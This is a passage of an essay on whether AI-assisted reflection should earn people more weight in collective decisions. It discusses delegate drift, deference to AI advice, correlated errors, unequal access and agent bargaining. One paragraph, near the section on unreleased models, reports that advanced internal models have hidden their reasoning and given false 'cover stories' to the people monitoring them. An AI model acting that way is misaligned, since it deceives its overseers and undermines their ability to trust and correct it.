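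The budget experiment offers limited evidence of the difference. After being represented by a delegate, participants changed their preferred budgets by an average of 13.9 percentage points. Some of this may be the ordinary inconsistency of people who answer the same question twice. But if much of it was a real change of mind, the delegates were arguing from instructions that were already becoming outdated.

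A direct test would have delegates predict what a random sample of people will conclude, give those people advisers and several months to reflect, and compare the predictions with their conclusions. Neither team ran such a test. A mini-public would then check the AI's predictions, which may be a better use for it than deciding on everyone's behalf.

### Drift towards the model's own views

A delegate that knows too little about someone seems to fill the gaps with whatever the underlying language model tends to produce. Low and colleagues compared opinions within the same discussion using cosine similarity, which measures how alike two texts are and equals 1 for identical texts. The average similarity was 0.745 when agents wrote opinions from their notes, and 0.649 when they had first interviewed their users about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with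 the same four words.

Users can also connect agents that run on other models, but these didn't add the expected variety, and the average similarity was 0.747. Opinions from agents with longer profiles were, if anything, slightly more alike.

This evidence is only suggestive. Only 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic, and people who complete an interview may have more unusual views to begin with. Similar opinions could also be accurate if the users happened to agree.

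Discussion between delegates may make the problem worse. Anthis and colleagues cite Taubenfeld and colleagues (2024), who gave agents distinct political positions and found that they drifted towards the model's own leanings as they debated. In Anthis and colleagues' first trials, agents representing simulated people drafted policies for governing groups of AI agents. All 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. The team got lasting disagreement only after changing the task to dividing a fixed budget. Delegates that agree this easily could report a consensus that the people they represent would not have reached.

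### Who the AI models well

Drift can turn equal weights into unequal ones. Suppose Ann and Bea's opinions about the farm are measured on a scale from 0 (all livestock) to 10 (all woodland), with Ann at 8 and Bea at 2. An AI that averages them with equal weights aims for 5. Now suppose the model's own position is 8. Ann's delegate has a lot of information about her, so its position is 90% Ann's view and 10% the model's, which is 8. Bea's delegate has less information about her, so its position is 60% Bea's view and 40% the model's, which is 4.4. The average is now 6.2. With perfect delegates, the AI would reach 6.2 only if it gave Ann a weight of 0.7 and Bea 0.3.

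If the model leaned towards livestock, at 2, the same errors would help Bea slightly, giving an average of 4.7, as if Ann's weight were 0.45. But Ann has spent months talking to an AI, quite possibly one built on the same model, so her new views are more likely than Bea's to be close to the model's. Drift also does the most damage to people whose views are furthest from the model's, such as Carl, who distrusts AI and would probably refuse the interview.

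Low and colleagues' result on profile length is a reason to doubt that the difference arises because Ann's adviser has months of transcripts and Bea's delegate has almost nothing. Interviews on the particular topic look more promising than old transcripts, but they take time, and Bea has little of it. An inference meant to spare her the effort of reflecting would therefore still work best for people with more free time.

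CEV could have a version of the same problem. Yudkowsky's rules give less positive influence to a volition with a lot of spread, and an AI that knows Ann better than it knows Bea will be less uncertain about where Ann would end up. Ann's extrapolated wishes would then count for more than Bea's, although nobody had decided that they should. A sufficiently good AI would avoid this by modelling everyone equally well.

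Delegates also differ in how forcefully they negotiate. In 5,947 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues found that a person's preferences had more influence on the final budget if she told her agent to write at length, to be less cooperative or to ask for specific numbers. Her preferences also had more influence if her agent spoke later or was built on one particular model. The sisters could deal with most of this by using the same model and instructions and rotating who speaks last. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each agent a fixed number of turns. None of these measures would fix a delegate that has misunderstood the person it represents.

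### Whether Bea is bound

Suppose the AI is right that a year of good reflection would lead Bea to value the wood for its own sake. She doesn't value it that way now. Does she have to accept a target based on an opinion she has never held?

Yudkowsky thinks that she needn't change her mind. He writes that CEV has no moral authority, and that he wouldn't be "under the slightest obligation" to move his own opinions towards it. He also thinks that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, other people should accept his decision, because people predict each other badly and are too fond of interfering for someone's own good. He allows a superintelligent AI to go further because he expects it to predict much better, and because he sees little difference between killing someone with a bullet and granting him a wish that will kill him. Delegates that seem to fill gaps with the underlying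 model's views haven't shown the predictive ability that would justify this exception.

His idea of distance suggests that inference is easiest to justify when it saves the least effort. If Bea would agree as soon as someone explained the point, the AI can explain it to her, and she will then hold the view herself without anyone having to infer it. If she would need years of education first, she has good grounds to object to living under the conclusion in the meantime, and no easy way to check it.

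Inferring what Bea would conclude is easier to justify as a reason for caution. The AI can warn her that she may regret giving up the grazing land, or make that part of the deal reversible, without telling her what she thinks about woodland. If the prediction is wrong, Ann loses some of the gains from trade and Bea has kept an option she didn't need. That is a much smaller wrong than replanting Bea's fields to suit values she never came to hold.

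Bea could also agree in advance to let a delegate speak for her. By Lafont's standard, her permission wouldn't be enough, but if the delegate had a good record of predicting what people like her conclude, she would have a reason to expect its decisions to match her own. She would also need real control over it afterwards, and the early evidence on that is discouraging. Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through one of Habermolt's own agents, only 8 had ever revised one.

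When someone revises an opinion, the site can't distinguish an agent's mistake from a change of mind. If Bea's delegate misrepresented her, she has a claim to undo whatever it agreed to on her behalf, but if she has changed her mind, she is asking for a renegotiation, as Ann did. Habermolt's agents apply a correction in later discussions but don't change the opinions they already gave, so the more a delegate has done, the more its user has to fix by hand.

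Low and colleagues try to prompt corrections with a weekly email that shows each user the action most likely to have misrepresented her. Bea, who has a job and two small children, may not open it, and the AI shouldn't take her silence for agreement.

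## Whether AI-assisted reflection improves views and brings them together

Ann's request for extra weight depends on the factual claim that reflecting with an AI improves people's views. If it only changes them, her months with the adviser give Bea no reason to concede anything. Bea would also like to know whether she and Ann would agree if she had the same help, because if so, the weights might hardly matter.

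### An experiment with seven minutes of reflection

The most relevant experiment is by Li and colleagues, who built the restrained chatbot that asks people about their reasons and assumptions. It had 1,173 participants in the United States, in 391 groups of three. Each participant read a neutral briefing on one policy (work requirements for Medicaid, live facial recognition by the police, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasters) and rated their agreement with the policy on a seven-point scale. For the next seven minutes, some participants talked to the chatbot, some wrote answers to the same basic questions, and some watched an unrelated video. They all then rated the policy again, discussed it by text for ten minutes with two other people, and gave a final rating.

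The researchers compared the discussions using the Discourse Quality Index, which gives higher scores to people who justify their positions, respect counterarguments and look for common ground. A language model did the scoring, and the team checked a sample of 108 messages by hand. Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video and 0.27 higher than groups that had done the writing exercise, which are small to moderate effects. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group, compared with the 50% expected if the chatbot had no effect. The writing exercise had no detectable benefit over the video.

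Nearly all the improvement came from groups whose members disagreed at the start, which is encouraging for talks between Ann and Bea. But the index measures how people argue, and someone can give careful, respectful reasons for a mistaken conclusion.

The results on changes of mind are more important for the weights.

| | Chatbot | Writing | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
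| Moved between for, neutral and against before the discussion | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Average change by the end, in points | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

The chatbot led people to change their minds sooner. People who had watched the video caught up during the discussion, and by the end the three averages were too close to tell apart. The direction of change didn't differ between the conditions either. On average, participants moved about a third of a point against facial recognition and against the Medicaid requirement, and hardly moved on broadcasting.

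Stopping the experiment just before the discussion and giving extra weight to everyone who had changed their mind would have rewarded people largely for changing early. The results don't show that the early changers were closer to the truth, and the experiment had no correct answers to compare their views with.

Some of the early changes didn't last. People in the chatbot condition moved by an average of 0.42 points before the discussion and 0.55 points during it, or 0.97 in total, but they finished only 0.73 points from where they began. Some of them must have moved one way and then back. Each point moved and then reversed adds two points to the total but none to the net change, so the discussion seems to have undone about 0.12 of the first 0.42 points, or a little under 30%. The proportion was similar for people who had watched the video. If Ann reopens the bargain before talking things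 over with Bea, she may be bargaining for views she will partly give up.

Everyone in a group had spent the seven minutes in the same way, so none of the groups resembled the sisters. Li and colleagues hope that one well-prepared person could raise the standard of a whole discussion, but that person could also dominate it, and nobody has yet run an experiment to find out. Li and colleagues also warn that their results don't carry over to ordinary commercial chatbots, which companies design to answer questions rather than to stay neutral.

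Bea can't assume that thinking alone would serve her as well. People who did the writing exercise ended up with slightly more extreme positions than those who watched the video (d = 0.14), and felt they understood the policy less. People who talked to the chatbot reported understanding the other side's reasons slightly better than those who wrote did, but this difference was no longer significant after the discussion.

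Manon Revel, one of the experiment's two senior authors, had already urged caution about using such tools. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) propose that AI could help a public understand itself by summarising people's reflective opinions. But they compare the result to a compass, which suggests directions without prescribing a route, and say that letting it settle binding decisions would be dangerously misguided. Changing the weight given to someone's values because of what people concluded with an AI would be a binding decision of this kind.

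### Weighing reasons or deferring to the adviser

Ann's new views are better evidence if she weighed the adviser's reasons than if she simply adopted its conclusions. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three UK experiments on whether people weigh an AI adviser's reasons or simply adopt its conclusions.

In the first, 189 people read everyday dilemmas, such as whether to honor an agreement to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 after discovering that it could sell for $300 online. They also read four sentences of advice recommending either the selfish or the altruistic choice. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote all the advice, but the researchers told half the participants that it came from a philosopher. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than people who read altruistic advice.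 The supposed author made no significant difference, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

In the second experiment, 490 people tried out an AI adviser before it advised them on a dilemma. The researchers had set it up to be either useful or ridiculous. For example, the ridiculous version told someone whose teammates weren't doing their share to hold daily interpretive dance sessions. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the ridiculous version's advice at −33 and the useful version's at 38. But when both versions gave the same sensible-sounding advice about the dilemma, they were about equally persuasive.

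In the third experiment, all 663 participants read a recommendation to take the selfish option. Some read good reasons for it, some read only a restatement of the facts, and some read absurd reasons, such as that a laptop might feel underappreciated at $200. The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, and adding good reasons didn't move them significantly further. The absurd reasons moved people about 7 points away from it, though the researchers hadn't predicted this and treat it cautiously. They conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and defer to it if it does. They also cite Krügel and colleagues (2026), who similarly found that adding a short justification to advice about a life-and-death dilemma didn't make it more persuasive.

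If Ann did the same, she is only as likely to be right as her adviser, and she added nothing of her own in her months of reflection. The second experiment also suggests that she might have given its advice just as much weight after noticing some obvious mistakes.

Still, it would be unfair to assume that Ann deferred. Most people can see why $300 is better than $200, so the bare recommendation may have prompted participants to think of the same reasons the longer advice gave. Four sentences about a stranger's laptop are also very different from months of argument about one's own farm. And an adviser like Li and colleagues' chatbot, which recommends nothing, gives its user much less to defer to. Bea could reasonably ask which kind of adviser Ann used. She could also ask Ann to defend her new view in conversation without the adviser, which would be hard if Ann had only deferred.

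### How well AI reasons about moral questions

The more people defer, the more the quality of the adviser matters. *MOREBENCH* (2025) tests models on 1,000 moral dilemmas, using more than 23,000 criteria for good reasoning written by 53 experts in moral philosophy. Fourteen models from 2025 met an average of 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful or illegal advice, but only 48% of those about explaining how competing considerations bear on one another. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so the adviser Ann would use now would probably score higher.

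A check on the scoring system is more useful here than the scores. The researchers asked two groups of experts to write high-quality reasoning for opposite answers to the same 30 dilemmas, and both sets of reasoning received almost the same marks. They wanted this result, because a test of reasoning shouldn't favour one conclusion. But it also means an adviser could score very well on this test and lead Ann to either conclusion about the pig shed.

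The models also applied some moral theories better than others when told which to use. They did best with Kantian ethics, which is about duties (65.9%), and utilitarianism (64.8%). They did worse with virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do (58.0%), and contractarianism, which bases morality on agreements that self-interested people would accept (56.7%). An adviser with the same strengths might make a better case for maximising the animals' welfare than for being a good farmer. That could bias all its users in the same direction, though the test measured only how well the models applied each theory, not how their advice affected people.

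### Ten users of one adviser

The evidence on whether users of one model come to think alike is indirect. Deference would make their views more alike if the model gives them all similar advice. AI delegates also seem to drift towards the views of the model they run on, which suggests that models can have an influence of their own. But Li and colleagues' chatbot didn't move people in a different direction from the video.

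The gap between the most extreme opinions in a discussion group shrank by an average of 0.56 points in the chatbot condition, 0.45 in the writing condition and 0.37 in the video condition. But this happened while people were talking to each other. Each reduction is reliably different from zero, but that doesn't establish that the reductions differ from one another. An experiment that followed people through months with the same adviser would be much more informative.

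Averaging many people's estimates helps much less when their errors are even partly shared. Suppose ten neighbours each estimate how much the pigs suffer, on a scale from 0 to 10. Each estimate contains one error from the neighbour's own judgement and another from the adviser she consulted. If the neighbours used different advisers with unrelated faults, both kinds of error would tend to cancel out in the average. If they all used the same adviser, only their personal errors would tend to cancel out, and the average would still contain the adviser's full error.

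The *variance* of errors measures their typical size. It is the average squared error when the errors have no overall tendency in one direction. If the personal error and the adviser's error each have a variance of 1, a single estimate has a variance of 2. The average of ten estimates has a variance of 0.2 with ten different advisers, but 1.1 with one shared adviser, because the shared error still contributes 1 and the personal errors contribute 0.1. Since 2 ÷ 1.1 is about 1.8, the average from ten neighbours who share an adviser is less accurate than the average from two independent judges.

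In general, n people whose errors have a correlation of r with one another are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. In the example, r is 0.5, because half of the variance in each estimate is shared.

| Correlation between errors | Ten users are worth | A thousand users are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

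When people's judgments are correlated, adding more people eventually provides little extra evidence. At a correlation of 0.5, a country of 50 million people who had all reflected with one system would provide about as much evidence as two independent judges. Log-odds weighting that treated them as 50 million separate opinions would be badly wrong.

Ann can fairly reply that people who haven't reflected share errors too. Bea's neighbours may all have learned about pigs from their parents and the same farming magazine. If an adviser made each of them question what they had learned, their errors could become less correlated. Bea has good reason to object to counting Ann's fellow users as independent, but she can't assume that her neighbours are independent either.

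Using several advisers would help if they made different mistakes. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, suggests building AIs that reason in different ways, for instance by giving different weight to intuitions about particular cases. If they still agreed, that would be evidence that their answer was true. But buying advisers from different companies might not provide enough variety for this test. The models in *MOREBENCH* came from five developers, and as a group they were better at the same two moral theories. Developers might also remove disagreements between advisers. An episode of Forethought's podcast raises the worry that selecting against moral conclusions that seem weird to humans could lock in something mediocre. Advisers all selected this way would agree with each other whether or not they were right.

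### Whether equal reflection would bring agreement

Suppose Bea gets her own months with a good adviser. Would the sisters then agree?

There are some reasons to expect AI-assisted reflection to bring people's views together. People with very different outlooks already agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom. Many moral disputes also stem from disagreements about facts, as when two people disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. A very capable AI could correct factual mistakes and point out plain errors in reasoning, and if those cause most disagreement, little disagreement would remain.

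Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill reject this argument in Forethought's essay on convergence and compromise. They think people agree about health and wealth largely because both are useful for almost any aim. Once technology can supply plenty of both, people will pursue their final aims more directly, which may differ greatly. For example, a life designed for the greatest possible pleasure might be featureless bliss with hardly any preferences. Someone who thinks a good life consists of satisfying one's preferences would see little to admire in such a life.

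They also point out that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk ten metres in any direction will still be close together, but they could end up far apart if they each walk 100 miles.

Superintelligent advice wouldn't necessarily bring people's views back together, since people could choose how and with whom to reflect. Politicians tend to pick advisers who share their outlook, and ask them for help acting on it rather than for reasons to abandon it. People might also ignore the results of reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who is buying their partner a birthday present and suspects that, after countless years of ethical thought, they could no longer justify putting their partner first. That person might well buy the present anyway.

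Their main argument applies whether or not there are moral facts. If there are, most people may find them strange or even alien. They might accept them and not care, or avoid learning them if accepting them would force them to care. If there are no moral facts, nothing draws everyone towards the same view. Ethics then has many *free parameters*, choices that neither evidence nor consistency can settle. Two people could both become utilitarians and still disagree about which possible experiences are best. They could also disagree about how to reflect, including how far to trust a strong intuition when it conflicts with a simple principle.

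This is persuasive as an answer to their question of whether most people would come close enough together to create a nearly ideal future. They believe that only a narrow range of futures would qualify, so even a small disagreement could waste most of the available value. Ann and Bea need much less agreement. Two utilitarians who disagreed about the best possible experience could still agree to improve the pig shed. In the walking comparison, everyone also starts at the same place. If people begin far apart because of different mistakes, correcting them could bring people closer.

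So equal reflection could plausibly settle much of what the sisters argue about, including the stream and perhaps the pigs. Whether a wood has worth of its own looks more like a free parameter, and they might well still disagree about it after months of good advice.

### Whether AI can do philosophy

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that even excellent advice would bring people to agree with each other, and Wei Dai doubts that the advice will be excellent. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Dai compares philosophy to the human hands in early AI-generated pictures, which often had four or six fingers even when the rest of the picture looked fine. Hands were hard partly because the training data had too few clear examples. But anyone can recognise a bad hand, and developers can photograph more good ones.

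Dai thinks philosophy has the same difficulties without the remedies. Good examples are scarce, and a lot of unhelpful writing is also called philosophy. Nobody can quickly produce more good examples, people don't understand well what makes them good, and it is hard to tell whether an AI is improving. Dai acknowledged that AI-generated hands later got much better, but this fits the argument, since hands were always easier to check than philosophy.

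Dai worries that technology will advance faster than people's ability to use it wisely, and that developers will optimise AI for persuasion, leaving people without a defence against bad but convincing philosophical arguments. Bea has the second worry about Ann's adviser.

A commenter replied that AI might learn philosophy from the existing literature and from human feedback, without any special effort. The commenter added that people would notice if it was incompetent and would refuse to rely on it, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at maths. Dai answered many of these points by saying that they were uncertain, and that this uncertainty left a lot of room for risk. The comparison with maths also seems weak, because a mathematician can check a proof step by step, but Bea has no similar way to check an argument about the worth of woodland.

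Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, is more hopeful about AIs' ability. Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, expects sufficiently advanced AIs to be capable of good philosophy by default. He thinks it will be harder to get them to use that ability in ways people would endorse. Ethics is especially difficult because, unlike with a forecast, no later event shows whether an answer was right. But Carlsmith doesn't think AI has to get every philosophical question right to be safe and useful, because many mistakes are recoverable and an AI that is unsure can often ask.

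The philosopher Timothy Williamson's view of his field offers another reason for hope. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* explains that he considers philosophy a science in the way that mathematics is, and much less unusual than many philosophers believe. If he is right, an AI that becomes good at other sciences is more likely to become good at philosophy too.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60% chance that AIs could, at least in principle, work out the correct answers to the major questions of ethics. One route relies on people's ability to recognise better philosophy than they can produce, which they often have. Human philosophers would train AIs slightly better than themselves, those AIs would judge the next generation, and so on. The researcher Carl Shulman suggests another plan, in which developers would build AIs that reason in different ways, see which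 did best on questions with checkable answers, such as those in maths and forecasting, and then ask those AIs about morality.

Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the weak point of Shulman's plan is that good reasoning might only make an AI's beliefs consistent, so an AI that started from the wrong moral intuitions could remain wrong. *MOREBENCH* slightly supports this doubt, because models' scores on it barely correlated with their results in maths or coding. But smaller models often beat larger ones on its main measure, possibly because they spelled out more of their steps, so the test may partly reward how fully a model writes out its reasoning.

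If Dai is right, people with AI advisers could agree on a mistake, and Bea's half of the weight is a useful safeguard against that. If the optimists are right, Ann has a better case for extra weight while Bea has no adviser, but Bea could become just as reliable once she had one. Carlsmith also allows that people may reflect in different directions with no single correct answer, for example on whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. In that case, a very good adviser could help each sister work out what she really thinks and leave them further apart.

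### How much the weights would matter

The sisters' bargain over grazing and footpaths shows how much depends on the views they both hold after reflection. Each has 10 points of concern to divide between the two issues. The example assumes that both have reflected, and uses the weighted Nash formula to compare equal weights with weights of 0.7 for Ann and 0.3 for Bea.

| After both have reflected | Equal weights | Ann 0.7, Bea 0.3 |
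|---|---|---|
| They want the same things | 10 each | 10 each |
| They disagree but prize different issues | 8 each | 8 each |
| They disagree and prize the same issue | 5 each | Ann 7, Bea 3 |

If they want the same things, the plan will be the same whatever the weights are. The weights then matter only for what the AI does before Bea catches up, such as selling the breeding herd, which she may not be able to reverse.

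In the second row, Ann puts 8 of her points on grazing and Bea puts 8 of hers on footpaths. They make the same trade as before, which remains the solution for any weight between 0.2 and 0.8. Moorhouse and MacAskill place much of their hope in trades like this. In one of their examples, people with common-sense values shape the Milky Way as they like, while total utilitarians take all the other galaxies humanity can reach. Both groups get nearly everything they want without agreeing about ethics.

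The weights matter most in the last row, where each extra 0.1 of weight given to Ann moves one point from Bea to her. But by this stage Bea has reflected too, so Ann can no longer claim extra weight for being the only one who has examined her values.

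## How unequal access is, and how it could become unequal weight

Most people are closer to Bea's position than to Ann's. Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of the world's working-age population used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026. The share was 28.8% in the Global North (roughly, the richer countries) and 16.2% in the Global South. *微软报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), also gives Microsoft's figures of 64.3% for Singapore and 33.0% for the United States. *S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption* (Nam, 2026) gives a figure of 40.6% for South Korea.

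Earlier figures from Microsoft (2026) make it possible to follow the gap over time.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | North as a multiple of South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

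The gap has widened in percentage points, but use grew by about a quarter in both groups, so the ratio has hardly changed.

The adoption levels are uncertain. Microsoft works from usage data, while Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* surveys a representative sample of Americans. In August 2026, 60.8% of those aged 18 to 64 said they used generative AI, nearly twice Microsoft's figure for the country. "Use" can also mean anything from asking for a recipe to arguing for months about one's values. In the same survey, workers spent 5.3% of all working hours using generative AI, or about two hours in a 40-hour week, and probably very little of that was reflection.

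Richer countries tend to use AI more. A Google report found a close correlation between AI use per person and GDP per person, according to Chiu (邱, 2026) in *AI也有貧富差距？*, an article in Taiwan's *Liberty Times*. Microsoft (2026) found that the ten countries with the largest gains in AI use in late 2025 were all high-income. In OECD countries, large firms are more than twice as likely to use AI as the average firm, according to Gibson (2026) in *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations*.

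Much of the gap in AI use between North and South seems to come from a lack of internet access. Microsoft reports that 90.1% of people in the North have internet access, compared with 65.7% in the South. Dividing AI use by internet access suggests that about 31% of connected people in the North used AI in early 2026, and about 23% in the South. If the South had the North's level of internet access, and newly connected people took up AI at the same rate as those already online, use there would rise from 15.4% to about 21%, closing nearly half of the gap. This rough estimate is probably too high, since the last people to get online may also have less money and less education.

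Using AI takes more than an internet connection. Only 48.2% of people in the South have digital skills, against 70.1% in the North, and the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak electricity, data and skills among the obstacles. Language also matters. According to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026*, AI spread faster in Asia partly because models got better at Asian languages. An adviser that handles someone's language badly would be poor at discussing her values with her.

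### Models that few people can use

Two people who both use AI can have very different advisers, partly because of price. Anthropic updated its Fable and Mythos models in September 2026 partly in response to complaints about cost, according to Axios's *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Cost is a bigger obstacle to months of reflection than to an occasional question, because the bill grows with every conversation.

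Some models aren't for sale at any price. In April 2026, Anthropic held back its Mythos model because of its hacking abilities, and OpenAI planned to offer a similar model to only a small set of companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). In August, Anthropic described "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and other work but which it had no plans to release. The model was noticeably better at many internal tasks, though Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a smaller jump than the one to Mythos earlier in the year.

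In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Mills also reported that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unproven for more than 150 years.

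If an AI company were one of the principals, it could therefore reflect with an adviser that none of the others could get. Its conclusions wouldn't necessarily be wiser, because proving theorems is different from giving good advice about values. Mills also reports that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or given false "cover stories" to satisfy the people monitoring them. The company would therefore have less reason to trust its more capable adviser, and the other principals couldn't examine it. Estlund's critic would have a fairly specific suspicion to raise against giving the company more weight.

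One option under discussion is for AI companies to keep their strongest models in-house and offer outsiders products for particular fields, such as science and maths. This could spread many of the benefits, but it might do little for someone who wants a strong adviser on moral questions.

### People who don't want an AI adviser

Carl, the sisters' sceptical brother, could use an AI adviser but would rather not. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) tested how AI affects people's willingness to take part in public discussions. In February 2025, they surveyed 1,850 adults in Germany, with quotas to match the population by age, gender, region and education.

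Each person read descriptions of six tasks involved in running a discussion, drawn at random from a list of twelve that included summarising contributions, checking facts and translating. Three descriptions said an AI would do the task, and three said a human would. After each one, people rated how interested they would be in taking part and how good they expected the discussion to be.

Average interest was 0.30 points lower (about 0.15 standard deviations) when an AI did the task, and expected quality was 0.29 points lower (about 0.22 standard deviations). Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this an *AI penalty*, though it is fairly small. People were especially wary of AI that summarised or organised arguments, which is much of what a reflective adviser does, but they rated AI fact-checkers about as highly as human ones.

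The penalty also varied with people's attitudes to AI. The study's estimates imply a penalty in interest of about 0.47 points for someone one standard deviation more worried than average about AI's risks, and about 0.13 points for someone one standard deviation less worried. The penalty was also smaller for people who saw large benefits in AI or more readily attributed human qualities to it, and those most favourable to AI had little or none. Income, education and having young children made no detectable difference, so Jungherr and Rauchfleisch describe a new *deliberative divide* based on attitudes to AI rather than on class or education.

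Money and time may still matter. The survey asked only whether people would be interested, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch note that a lack of time may matter more when people have to spend it. Bea could be very interested and still never find a free evening. Reluctance may also fade with experience. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch cite a 2024 study by Tessler and colleagues in which people who had tried AI facilitation were more satisfied with it than with human facilitation. But wider access won't necessarily bring trust. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), which covers 37 countries, reports high levels of worry about AI in Western ones.

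If reflecting with AI earned extra weight, differences in trust could bias the shared target even if everyone had equal access. Suppose a group has 50 people who trust AI and 50 who are wary of it, and all of them are offered the same free AI adviser. Forty of the trusting people accept and 20 of the wary ones do, and the group then counts each reflected view double. The trusting half now has 90 units of weight and the wary half has 70, or 56% and 44%. This would be a serious problem if the group had to decide how much to let AI run, because the rule for weighing opinions would already favour the people who trust AI.

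### Bargaining through a weaker agent

Unequal AI assistance can also affect negotiations over a shared target, and the person who loses may not notice. In Anthropic's experiment *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. The models then negotiated with one another without consulting anyone, and the employees later exchanged the goods.

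Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, although only one led to real exchanges. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know about the difference.

People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Users with the weaker agent therefore lost about 13% of the average price of $20.05 when selling and 12% when buying. Some differences were much larger. In one case, a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, while an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

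Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Participants also ranked their results from all four markets. Among the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. With so few people, the experiment might have missed a modest preference for Opus. The stakes were also low, and the participants were colleagues who had volunteered to let an AI spend $100 for them, so people might look more closely at a deal about their land.

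The evidence is mixed on whether Bea could make up for a weaker agent by telling it to be tough. In Anthropic's market, aggressive instructions had no significant effect on prices once the researchers accounted for sellers' higher asking prices. Toughness did help in Anthis and colleagues' simulated budget discussions.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) reports results similar to *Project Deal*'s from simulated consumer markets, where people with less capable agents faced significant financial losses against stronger ones. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), language models negotiated conservatively and accepted most offers, whereas people made concessions to be fair. An agent that accepts most offers would do badly against Ann if she could make take-it-or-leave-it proposals. The same study found that total gains can be similar even when the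 parties behave very differently, so the sisters couldn't judge whether their talks had been fair by how well the farm as a whole was doing.

Bea's satisfaction with a deal is therefore weak evidence that it was fair. A better check would be to rerun the negotiation with the agents swapped. If Ann gets 6 points when she has the stronger model and 4.5 when Bea has it, the sisters will know that the models are affecting the result, and they can start again with the same model on both sides.

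### A contest for weight

If reflection earned weight, people would have a reason to compete at it. Economists often model such competition as a simple contest in which each person's share of the prize equals her share of the total effort. The sisters' version is only an illustration, but it shows how a difference in cost becomes a difference in weight.

Let a be the number of hours Ann reflects and b the number Bea does. Ann's weight is a / (a + b), and Bea has the rest. Having all of the weight is worth V more to each sister than having none. An hour costs Ann c, but it costs Bea 3c because she has to pay for childcare.

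Each sister keeps adding hours until the next one costs as much as the extra weight is worth to her. One more hour raises Ann's weight by about b / (a + b)², and Bea's by about a / (a + b)². They therefore stop where

V × b / (a + b)² = c for Ann

V × a / (a + b)² = 3c for Bea

Dividing Bea's equation by Ann's gives a / b = 3. Ann does three-quarters of the reflecting, so her weight is 75% and Bea's is 25%. Since b is a quarter of the total, Ann's equation gives a total of V / 4c hours. Ann reflects for 3V / 16c hours at a cost of c each, and Bea reflects for V / 16c hours at a cost of 3c each. Each sister spends 3V / 16, or 18.75% of the prize, and together they spend 37.5%.

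Suppose the prize is worth $16,000, and an hour of reflection costs Ann $10 and Bea $30. Ann reflects for 300 hours and Bea for 100, so each spends $3,000. Net of these costs, Ann's influence is worth $9,000 and Bea's is worth $1,000. With fixed equal weights and no contest, each would have had $8,000. The contest leaves Ann $1,000 better off and Bea $7,000 worse off, and their combined loss of $6,000 is the amount they spent on reflection.

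| Cost of Bea's hour compared with Ann's | Ann's weight | Bea's weight | Share of the prize they spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice as much | 67% | 33% | 44% |
| Three times as much | 75% | 25% | 37.5% |
| Nine times as much | 90% | 10% | 18% |

Equal costs give equal weights, but they also make the contest more intense. The sisters spend half the prize and end up with the weights they started with. So giving Bea the same means as Ann would make the result fairer, but it wouldn't end the contest.

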